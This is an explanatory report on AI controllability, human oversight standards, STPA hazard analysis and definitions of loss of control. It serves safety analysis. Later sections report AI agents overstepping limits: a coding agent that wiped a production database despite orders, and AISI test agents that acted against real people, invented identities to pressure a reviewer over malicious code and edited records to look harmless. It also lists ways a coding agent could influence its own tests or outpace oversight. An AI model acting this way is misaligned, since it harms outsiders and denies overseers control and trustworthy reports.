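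*v*(*v*/*b* + *d*) + *v*²/(2*b*) = *vd* + 3*v*²/(2*b*)

before it stops, even if the supervisor reacts instantly. That is 3 metres with no delay and 9 metres with a delay of three seconds. If a worker is 5 metres away, the reports may be at most one second late, and any time the supervisor needs to react has to come out of that second.

The robot therefore fails the reporting condition for this purpose, but the same delay would be acceptable in an empty warehouse. Engineers could speed up the reports, or add a time stamp and have the screen show "unknown" whenever the latest report is more than a second old. The supervisor would then keep the worker out of the aisle. A warning lamp on the robot might be simpler. It has no network delay, and TS 8200 lets controllers observe a system's physical behaviour directly.

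### User controllability and organisational control

Related standards use similar terms with different meanings. According to ISO/IEC, the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 classes *user controllability* as part of usability and emphasises the interface, whereas TS 8200 focuses more on the functions behind it. A robot with a stop function hidden three menus deep has the function but poor user controllability. A robot could also have a prominent stop button that is not connected to any function.

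ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, uses "control" for an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk. Training courses, access rules and approval procedures are controls in this sense. A company could have all of these and still own a robot that nobody can stop. Anyone who reads "insufficient controls" in a risk register therefore has to find out whether the entry refers to the company's procedures or the machine.

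Neither meaning specifies how much attention control should require. TS 8200 takes its engineering definition of control from an older software vocabulary, in which controlling means monitoring the output, comparing it with the expected result and correcting any difference. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) objects that existing descriptions of controllability give too little guidance on designing human-AI interaction. Because people use AI to save themselves work, the paper calls for designs that don't require users to monitor the system in detail or intervene routinely. That aim is reasonable, but users who rarely intervene get little practice, which was Bainbridge's worry about automation.

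### Levels, learning systems and tests

ISO/IEC sell the 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs. The free preview ends early in the sixth of the specification's nine clauses and shows only the headings of later clauses. Clause 7 contains general requirements, separate requirements for continuously learning systems, and *controllability levels*. The headings do not show how many levels there are or what a system must do to reach each one. The introduction describes a spectrum from no external control to direct control, which the levels may divide into steps.

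A system that keeps learning needs its own requirements, because a test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. If a robot later learns to take corners faster, the stopping distance measured in the test may no longer hold, even though nobody has changed its code. Its owner would have to repeat the stop tests at intervals, or limit what the robot can learn so that its speed and braking stay within the tested range.

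Clause 9 covers verification and validation, and the annexes give examples of how to document both. The AI vocabulary, as reproduced by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3, defines *verification* as confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and *validation* as confirming that it fulfils the requirements of a particular intended use. If the specification allows a reporting delay of three seconds, the warehouse robot passes verification but fails validation in an aisle where workers may be 5 metres away.

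The clause also distinguishes functional from non-functional testing. In software testing generally, a functional test would check whether the stop command stops the robot. A non-functional test would measure how quickly the robot stops, or check whether the command still works when a hundred other robots are using the same network. A further heading, "retrospective validation", suggests a check on systems already in use. This would be valuable for controllability, since radio links and brakes deteriorate and supervisors change.

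### Hazard lists without an entry for controllability

A team that works from a published list of AI hazards may never consider controllability. The list that Schnitzer and colleagues drew up at Siemens, for example, has no entry for poor controllability. They compiled it from the literature with one industrial application in mind, a neural network that detects dangerous ground faults in a power grid. The network only raises an alarm, and a human decides what to do. Such a system is easy to stop, which may explain the omission. They describe the list as an initial version that mainly covers deep neural networks, and they intend to extend it.

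Several entries concern the reporting condition, including an inappropriate degree of transparency to end users, lack of explainability, and failure to give a correct level of confidence with each output. No entry concerns the execution condition. This omission matters because teams begin each stage of development by filtering the list for relevant hazards. They have to justify leaving out a listed hazard, but nothing prompts them to consider an unlisted one.

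An entry for poor controllability would be easy to add. Schnitzer and colleagues classify each hazard by the development stage at which it arises, whether it is technical, socio-technical or procedural, and whether it concerns the AI software or the whole application. Poor controllability would arise at scoping, deployment and monitoring. It would be technical, because testers can measure how long a stop takes, and it would concern the whole application, because the brakes and the radio are outside the AI software. The acceptance criterion could be the maximum stopping distance.

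Machinery safety has long had entries like the one on stopping in the University of York's hazard list. Schnitzer and colleagues modelled their own hazard list on the one in Annex I of the EU's machinery directive. That annex requires, among other things, that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command.

### Human oversight under Article 14

ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The EU's AI Act makes such oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

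- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

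Monitoring and interpretation depend on the reporting condition of TS 8200, and overriding and stopping depend on the execution condition. Automation bias can occur even when a system meets both conditions. For example, a bank's software can display the reasons for its recommendations and offer a "reverse" button, but a clerk who approves 200 recommendations a day may never press it.

A system can also satisfy TS 8200 and still violate Article 14. The specification allows any authorised external agent to be the controller, including software, but Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. An automatic monitor that stops a robot faster than any human could is a good controller under TS 8200, but if the law classes the robot as high-risk, the provider must still let people oversee it. The specification's example also does not treat the wrongly refused loan as an unsafe state, whereas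 Article 14 calls for the ability to reverse the refusal because it aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) criticises the Act for never expressly defining human oversight and for scattering its elements over several provisions. The overseers' competence, for instance, falls under Article 26, which applies to the organisations that use the system. The provider of the credit software is therefore responsible for the button, while the bank must have a clerk who knows when to press it. A risk analysis has to cover both responsibilities, since a failure in either leaves the applicant without a remedy.

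These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

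### Thresholds for an assessor

To pass or fail a system, an assessor needs to know how late a report may be and how often a stop command may fail. The public text of TS 8200 gives neither limit. It requires control to have "acceptable side effects" and a state to last long enough for testing, and it bases the tolerance that defines a stable state on business requirements. The controllability levels in clause 7 might add criteria, but they could hardly set a single time limit that suits both a loan application and a moving robot.

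Some of the wording in TS 8200 became softer between the proposal that BSI posted for comment and the published version. In the proposal, a control transfer "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, while in the published introduction it "ideally" stays within such limits. The effectiveness of control transfer needed to be tested under the proposal, but under the published version it can be tested. The introduction also describes the document as primarily guidance. A customer can therefore learn very little about how quickly a robot stops from a manufacturer's claim to follow TS 8200.

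Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not supply the missing numbers either, such as a maximum time for a stop. Following TS 8200 would not create a presumption that a system complies with the Act, because only European harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts, do that.

Using the specification, an assessor can ask the developer to name the controller, the control points, the safe state and what it takes to reach it. The developer should do this for each hazard, because the limits depend on the hazard. For the worker 5 metres from the robot, "reasonable time" means a reporting delay of at most one second. The assessor can then set a failure rate and test for it. If the robot stops and reports in time in all of 300 independent trials, the formula used for driver tests supports a failure rate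 of no more than 1% per command. That may be enough for a robot that has to make an emergency stop once a year, but it would allow a failure about every four days in a robot that relies on the stop command every hour.

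## Analysing the causes of lost control

If a robot does not stop after three out of 300 stop commands, its owner knows how often control fails but not why. Similarly, a C3 controllability rating for a steering fault does not explain why some drivers fail to avoid the harm. Analysts can look for the reasons with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with John Thomas. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part has broken.

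*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, describes a driverless vehicle travelling at 30 km/h on a closed site. Its designers consider this speed safe because no people are nearby. Rain makes the road slippery, the vehicle needs more room to brake, and it crashes because it received no command to slow down. An analyst who starts by looking for broken components would find none.

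### The four steps

Analysts first list the losses that the people responsible for the system would find unacceptable, such as deaths, lost money or stolen secrets. They then identify the hazards, which are system states that could lead to these losses. They invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. If the hazard is that a car gets too close to the vehicle ahead, the constraint is that the car must keep a safe distance. Further constraints specify how the system should recover if it breaks the original constraint.

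The second step is to draw a diagram of the *control structure*, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. A controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation. Each has a *process model*, which is its representation of what it controls, and a *control algorithm*, which is how it chooses what to do. A driver's process model is a mental picture of the car and traffic, and the driver's control algorithm is a set of habits and rules.

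In the third step, analysts go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four kinds of *unsafe control action*, which braking illustrates well:

- The controller does not act when it should, such as when there is an obstacle ahead.
- The controller acts when it should not, such as by braking hard with a lorry close behind.
- The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
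- The controller stops acting too soon or continues for too long, such as by releasing the brakes before the car has slowed enough.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that a complete description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the action, how the action is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because hard braking can prevent a collision in one situation and cause one in another.

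The fourth step is to find *loss scenarios*, which explain how the unsafe action or the hazard could arise. Thomas's 2024 version of the method sorts them into four classes. In the first, a controller with accurate feedback still chooses wrongly, for instance because it misunderstands the system's state. In the second, the feedback is missing, late or wrong. In the third, a correct command is lost or distorted on its way. In the fourth, the command arrives but the system does not respond as expected. The second class matches the reporting condition in TS 8200, and the last two match its execution condition. The first has no counterpart there because it concerns the controller rather than the machine.

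### Late braking on a motorway

Monkhouse applied STPA to a level 2 highway assistant of the kind that Alfa Romeo sells. It controls the car's speed, following distance and position in the lane, while the driver keeps a light hand on the wheel. Suppose the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one. The assistant cannot brake hard enough, so it asks the driver to take over. One full row of the analysis could look like this:

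| Part of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Someone dies |
| Hazard | The car is about to hit an object in its path |
| Constraint | The car must stop or steer clear before it reaches the object |
| Control action | Braking |
| Unsafe control action | The driver brakes too late after the request to take over |
| Scenario: wrong choice | The driver has never had such a request and is startled, or hesitates between braking and changing lanes |
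| Scenario: poor feedback | Strong sunlight makes the warning on the instrument panel unreadable |
| Scenario: broken command path | A faulty pedal sensor delays the braking command |
| Scenario: poor response | The brakes work, but the road is wet and the car slows too little |
| Requirements | Add a sound to the warning and state what the driver must do; check the pedal sensor against a second one; leave a longer gap in the wet |

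The unsafe action, the startled or hesitant driver and the unreadable warning come from Monkhouse's analysis. The pedal sensor, the wet road and the requirements are illustrative.

Calculating the stopping distance shows which of these requirements matter most. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop. If the stationary vehicle comes into view 100 metres ahead, the driver has to start braking within 1.3 seconds, and any delay in the warning shortens that time. Since some drivers take more than four seconds to brake, even a perfect warning would not be enough for everyone. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², the driver has about a tenth of a second, and a better warning cannot solve that problem. The assistant has to drive more slowly in the wet, detect the obstacle sooner or brake harder by itself. A C3 rating would have required rigorous development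 without showing that any of these changes were needed.

### Control shared by driver and automation

An STPA diagram normally puts the driver at the top, as an operator who gives orders to the automation. Monkhouse objects that this misrepresents assisted driving, because the driver and the automation can both turn the steering wheel at the same time. The older MISRA diagram of a car doesn't help much either, because it has a single box for the driver's control and no place for the automation.

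Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, first tried splitting that box in two. This complicated the diagram but showed how differently a person and a machine perceive the same road. They then replaced the box with three levels of control from Michon's 1985 model of driving: strategy, for decisions such as the choice of route; manoeuvring, for tasks that last a few seconds, such as following another car; and control, for nearly automatic actions such as small steering corrections. They also added a block for perception and another for the mismatch between what the driver or automation expects and what the senses or sensors report. For each task, the analyst records who does it, who monitors it and who keeps it safe.

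They tried the model on adaptive cruise control, cruise control with lane centring, and a traffic jam assistant. When another car cuts in, the cruise control does not react until that car is well into the lane, whereas an attentive driver sees it coming and brakes earlier. They also found that their list of driving tasks omitted deciding when it is appropriate to use the automation, which can be hard. Audi offered traffic jam assistants on two car models, but only one could follow a line of cars around a stranded vehicle. A driver used to that car could easily expect too much of the other.

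Monkhouse's thesis turns the model into a method of analysis. The analyst uses the table of responsibilities to find the control actions that the driver and automation share, and examines only those. For the highway assistant, this left two of nine control actions, the car's intended path and its acceleration. The STPA diagram that Becker and colleagues drew for lane centring alone has more than 20 control actions. Monkhouse also adds questions to the fourth step about what the driver believes the automation is doing and how long the driver needs to interpret an event, choose a response and carry it out.

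These questions are useful when neither controller is acting maliciously. Suppose a driver sees an object far ahead and then feels the assistant steer slightly. The driver assumes the assistant has detected the object too and is steering around it, when it is only centring the car in its lane. Or suppose the driver accidentally nudges the wheel, the assistant registers this as an override and switches off, and nobody is steering. For the second case, Monkhouse proposes a steering threshold like the one in UN Regulation 157, and a requirement that the system's current state be obvious at all times.

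The evidence that analysts find more with the method than with ordinary STPA is weak, and Monkhouse calls the evaluation "somewhat inconclusive". Monkhouse did two of the case studies as desk exercises. In one, Monkhouse found that lane centring could follow old, erased markings through roadworks, and could not find this hazard in Becker and colleagues' analysis. But the comparison was unfair because Becker and colleagues had deliberately excluded hazards that arise without an electronic fault. Monkhouse also could not tell whether the finding came from the method or from personal experience.

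A workshop with engineers at Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, was a more independent test. The engineers liked the three levels and thought that the model kept the human "inside the control loop", but they ran out of time to apply the whole method to their level 4 system. When they filled in the table of responsibilities individually, their answers differed. The disagreement may have come from a weakness in the method or from different knowledge of the system. Monkhouse suggests having design teams analyse a production system with both methods, which would be the right test. Until then, the best reason to use the method is that it makes the analysis smaller and requires a team to write down who is responsible for what.

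### From cars to AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA works for AI. They applied it to a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The basic steps carried over to all three, but the analysts had to adapt them to systems that are harder to understand, act more independently or produce more complex output. Agreeing on what counts as a loss is also harder, because people disagree about which images are harmful, whereas everyone considers a plane crash a loss.

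In December 2025, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled a table of causes that analysts can use as prompts. They took a simple loop in which people supervise a system containing AI, and asked how the AI could make each part of the loop fail:

| Part of the loop | How control can fail |
|---|---|
| The supervisors' rules | The rules are missing or out of date, or the supervisors are too slow or too dependent on the system to switch it off |
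| The supervisors' beliefs | They misjudge the AI's goals, overestimate or underestimate its abilities, or miss a change in its surroundings |
| The system containing the AI | The AI pursues different goals from the intended ones, or gives the intended goals different priorities |
| Commands and feedback | Messages are late, incomplete or wrong, or the system does not accept the supervisor as authorised |

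Several of these causes come from people. For example, supervisors may relax a safeguard after a quiet year because they mistake luck for proof that it was unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues stress that control can weaken in this way long before an accident, and recommend regular audits, as well as checks whenever the system changes. The table also includes an AI that disobeys a command because it correctly recognises that the command is dangerous. The supervisors have still lost some control, even if the outcome is good.

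Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. One unsafe control action is withdrawing an inadequate agent too late, which supervisors might do if they miscalculate its error rate from samples of its work. The example shows that the prompts are usable, but they chose the example themselves. The table covers only one type of control loop, during operation, and leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves. They leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than its supervisors.

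### Eight hazards for a coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, from June 2026, applies STPA to a more specific case, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The company is generic, and the researchers reconstructed its safeguards from published documents. Safety staff and software engineers supervise the agent, which changes the company's code. The study counts the loss of human control over that code or the company's infrastructure as one of six losses. Its hazards are therefore states in which people may still have control but could soon lose it:

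- The AI has more permissions than its task requires.
- Its output goes into use without effective independent checks.
- Important monitoring data reach people only after automated filtering.
- The safeguards do not match the AI's real abilities or independence.
- The task goes beyond what the AI has been validated for.
- The AI operates faster than the oversight process can detect a problem and intervene.
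- The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to evaluate it.
- Other systems have come to depend on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

No component has to fail for any of these to occur. In one unsafe control action from the study, the safety staff stop the agent only after it has produced something harmful. Any of the four classes of scenario can explain the delay. The staff may recognise the problem but have to wait for approval, or the alert may be stuck in a queue. The stop command may fail to reach the agent, or it may work, but other systems have already picked up the harmful output.

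### A time limit for oversight

To prevent the sixth hazard, the study requires the delay in oversight to be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity". A delay is a length of time and a velocity is a rate, so the two cannot be compared directly. The requirement makes sense if both sides are times:

*w* + *r* + *d* + *s* < *h*

Here *w* is the wait before monitoring covers an unsafe action, *r* is the time until a person has reviewed it, *d* is the time to decide, and *s* is the time to stop the agent and contain the result. On the other side, *h* is the time from the action until serious harm can no longer be prevented. The inequality has to hold for the slowest plausible response and the fastest plausible harm, not just for the averages.

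The study assumes that human review comes about 30 minutes after a session ends, and that some sessions last for hours or a whole day. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous change at the start of an eight-hour session, a decision takes 10 minutes and stopping takes one. The left side of the inequality is then 480 + 30 + 10 + 1 = 521 minutes. If the change goes live automatically after two hours, oversight comes almost seven hours too late. Reviewing faster would barely help, because nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the session to end. If monitoring instead covers the work every 15 minutes, the total falls to 56 minutes and the inequality holds by about an hour.

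The agent's speed enters through *h*. If it takes *n* actions to cause the harm and the agent performs *v* actions per minute, then *h* = *n*/*v*, and the limit on speed is

*v* < *n* / (*w* + *r* + *d* + *s*).

With a total delay of 56 minutes and a harm that takes 280 actions, the agent must stay below five actions per minute. At 20 per minute, it would cause the harm in 14 minutes. The study proposes slowing the agent down or holding back its output until oversight catches up. Holding back the output is often better because it lengthens *h*, the time until harm, while the agent keeps working at full speed. When a single action does immediate harm, *h* is practically zero, and only a check beforehand can help.

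The inequality can also fail without any change to the agent or the rules. The study cites a developer whose staff review about thirty summaries a week. If a team with that capacity received forty a week, its backlog would grow by ten a week, and after twelve weeks a new case would wait four weeks for review. A company therefore has to keep measuring these times.

The June 2026 study used two other methods to look for problems that STPA might miss. One was an analysis of published safety documents, which gave someone the authority to deploy a model internally before a full audit but named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict it. Such a person may exist in practice, but outsiders cannot check. The other, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into a dangerous result. This analysis suggested that even careful reviewers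 may accept an agent's explanation of its code instead of judging the code independently. Both findings come from documents, and only companies' own records could show how common these problems are.

### Long lists without probabilities

STPA's main advantage is that it covers causes that fault-based methods tend to miss. A failure modes and effects analysis, for example, starts from a list of components, which has no obvious place for a slippery road, a misleading display or an overloaded reviewer. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on autonomous vehicles in which STPA also included causes that span several systems. It cites another study, of a nuclear plant's cooling system, in which STPA found every hazard scenario that earlier techniques had identified. These comparisons show that STPA has broader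 coverage, but not that finding the extra scenarios prevented accidents, and some of those scenarios may be too unlikely to matter.

STPA does not show which causes matter most, because it produces no probabilities. It assumes the worst case and, as Berger notes, generally gives no credit for safeguards already in place. The June 2026 study deliberately leaves its hazards unranked, because estimates based on public information would look more precise than they are. That is honest, but a manager with money for only three improvements still has to choose which hazards to address.

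Lists of unsafe control actions and their causes can be very long. One STPA of an adaptive cruise control system, cited by Zhong and colleagues, identified 33 unsafe control actions before their causes were analysed. For the coding agent, which had only three controllers and seven control actions, a language model generated about 250 loss scenarios. The researchers checked these and used another instance of the model to group them into roughly 30 general patterns. This made the list readable, but a general entry such as "the feedback is late" helps an engineer much less than one that identifies a specific alert in a specific queue. The researchers also warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios are considered.

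Different analysts also produce different results, because they must decide where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which losses matter. The June 2026 study accepts this and argues that the method at least makes these judgements open to inspection. The driverless pod workshop showed that experts also disagree when they rate controllability. Disagreements over an STPA diagram are easier to investigate, because a reviewer can point to a missing feedback arrow, while a C2 rating alone does not show the reasoning behind it.

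### Combining STPA with ISO 26262 ratings

STPA finds causes without ranking them, so engineers have tried to combine it with ISO 26262, which ranks hazards but does not explain them. Becker and colleagues used STPA and older techniques to identify the hazards of lane centring, then rated those hazards. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Soleimani and colleagues that also assigns ASILs to hazards found with STPA. Berger ranks STPA results with a Risk Priority Number, which in failure modes and effects analysis combines scores for severity, frequency and ease of detection.

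Zhong and colleagues, engineers at the Chinese car maker BYD, apply the ratings within STPA. They treat the whole car as one system, divide its functions into groups such as motion control, and identify the unsafe control actions. They then rate each action for severity, exposure and controllability, and use the ratings to narrow the search for causes. This method addresses the problem of long lists and covers hazards that arise with or without a fault in a single analysis.

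However, rating a failure before searching for its causes creates a risk. Suppose lane centring can stop unexpectedly, and the analyst rates this as mild because an attentive driver would notice the warning and steer. If the team then skips the search for causes, it leaves that assumption untested and may never discover that the fault that stops the lane centring also silences the warning.

Teams can avoid this by using the first rating only to decide which causes to examine first. If an action gets a mild rating because people are expected to cope, the team should still check whether those people would receive the warning, have enough time and have a working control. If a scenario removes one of these, the team should rate the action again for that scenario.

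## Loss of control as a risk category for general-purpose AI

An engineer analysing a car or a warehouse robot knows what the machine is for and who is supposed to stop it. General-purpose AI models can write code, draft contracts and operate other software, so they have no single purpose and often no single operator. Some rules for these models therefore list loss of control as a separate risk, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and developers have to work out what it would mean for each model. Public bodies prioritise it differently. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses mainly on risks such as cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

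### Four definitions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and the drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to qualify. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, uses "loss of control" for risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Because of the "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough, so staff who can switch a model off at any moment may still have lost control of it if they cannot rely on it to follow directions.

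The EU definition does not mention injury or how long the failure lasts. Other parts of the code narrow it somewhat. They describe systemic risks in general as ones that could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale, and under them developers are to settle doubtful cases by considering how probable and severe the harm is. Irreversibility counts towards treating a risk as systemic but is not required.

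The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, defines loss of control much more narrowly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside of anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this left it unclear whether a very costly recovery would count, which the new wording settles. The word "anyone" also excludes cases where thieves steal a model and run it for their own purposes, because the thieves control it even though its developer does not.

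*California SB 53* (2025), a law on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. For example, the loss-of-control clause would apply to an agent that wiped a hospital's records only if a patient was hurt as a result. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also mentions a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only as a possible cause of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

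China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024, treats loss of control as a future danger. It describes AI that might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. A system that merely ignores a stop command does not fit that description, however much damage it does. A revised edition in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

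| Document | Who must hold control | Over what | Must the failure last? | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans | A general-purpose model | No | No, though the code concerns risks with large effects |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Anyone at all | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes, or be extremely costly to end | Not stated |
| California SB 53 | The developer or user | A model above the computing threshold | No | Yes |
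| China's framework, 2024 edition | Humans | AI in general | Not stated | Not stated |

Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the EU wording, because the agent did not reliably follow directions. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people easily regained control, and it would not be a reportable loss of control under SB 53, because nobody was injured.

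Some definitions are broader still. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a US Senate bill under which an AI system that operates beyond its intended scope is already in a loss-of-control scenario. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. By contrast, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition because it covers only catastrophic cases, which need a different kind of emergency response. This narrow definition makes sense for emergency planners, but a regulator who wants to learn from small failures needs a broader one, because by the time the narrow one applies it is too late to learn much.

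### The Loss of Control Playbook

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a scale with three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

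This scale is based on a review of 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. Of the passages that explained in detail how AI could cause a bad outcome, 40 fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of those were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic cost. Four ended in human extinction, and the others included pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.

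They plotted each scenario by *severity*, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic cost to represent both, and converted it into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

Stix and colleagues set the top of the scale, a score of 100, at a cost of $550 trillion. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. They based this boundary on a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation.

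Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so a scenario cannot score high on one axis of their chart and low on the other. Yet an attack that does $50 billion of damage in an hour and then ends by itself is a different control problem from one that does $1 million a day and that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are not always equivalent and invite others to refine the method.

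The lower boundary is also uncertain. All 12 scenarios cost at least $30 billion, so none helps show where a deviation ends. The 2011 assessment had a lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid could therefore meet the government's threshold for a national event and still be a deviation on the Playbook's scale. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact, and the degrees are more useful as vocabulary than measurement. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, recommends that policies distinguish between the degrees, because a minor failure and a serious crisis call for different legal duties.

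The proposed measures don't depend on the scale. Stix and colleagues consider the science of AI capabilities too immature to build rules on, so they concentrate on what people can decide about a system from outside. For a coding agent, a company would first examine the *deployment context*, such as whether the code runs a power station and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It would then limit the agent's *affordances*, its means of affecting the world, such as by removing unneeded internet access, and finally restrict its *permissions* to the minimum for the task. These measures make the fault smaller, as a torque limit on a steering motor does, instead of relying on someone to catch it.

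Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to erode such limits. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access for a single malfunction to cause a loss of control. Making AI pursue the goals people intend, known as solving alignment, would not remove this danger, because ordinary malfunctions could still occur. They recommend delaying that state and preparing for it with threat modelling, emergency plans, testing and monitoring. Their argument is theoretical and includes no probabilities, but the measures would be worthwhile even if the forecast is too pessimistic.

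### Agents that went beyond a test

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations during tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which staff tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

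The behaviour began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, a security monitor flagged unusual traffic, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents had no instructions either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by permitted means. This explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs an agent did the same despite having what it needed to solve the task as intended.

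This was a deviation on the Playbook's scale because staff contained it quickly and it did little damage. If the reviewer had accepted the code and it had spread to thousands of companies, the behaviour might have become a bounded loss of control. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Under the drone regulators' definition, an operation is already out of control if its outcome depends largely on luck.

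The incident does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because AISI regained control within an hour of the alert. It would not be a reportable loss of control under SB 53 either, since nobody was injured. SB 53 also covers models that use deception to subvert controls, but only if they deceive their own developer, whereas these agents deceived outsiders. The agents obtained outside accounts, which resembles the resource acquisition in China's framework, but they did so to finish a test, not to take control from anyone.

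The EU wording fits best because AISI could shut the models down but could not rely on them to stay within the task. It applies even though the agents disobeyed no explicit instruction, since operators can hardly direct agents reliably if they have to foresee and forbid every unacceptable method. The attempt to insert malicious code also plausibly qualifies as what the EU code calls a *near miss*, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

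The incident is harder to place on the warning levels from 0 to 5 that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose. Level 1 is for behaviour that occurs only in research or controlled tests, while the signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and a combination of three or more indicators in one case. The agent behind the most serious attempt deceived and manipulated people, acquired resources without authorisation, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public. Because the levels depend on both where something happened and what happened, it is unclear which one applies when an agent in a test acts on the real world.

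AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of tests. In a further investigation later that month, AISI (2026) still described the incident as serious, although it caused no real-world harm. An investigator who followed only SB 53's injury criterion would have had no reason to examine the incident.

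### Measuring whether a stop takes effect

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review about military systems, proposes a definition of loss of control that an operator can test. Under this definition, control has failed if accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope within the time the mission requires. This holds whether or not the system intended to defy anyone, and even if people later regain control.

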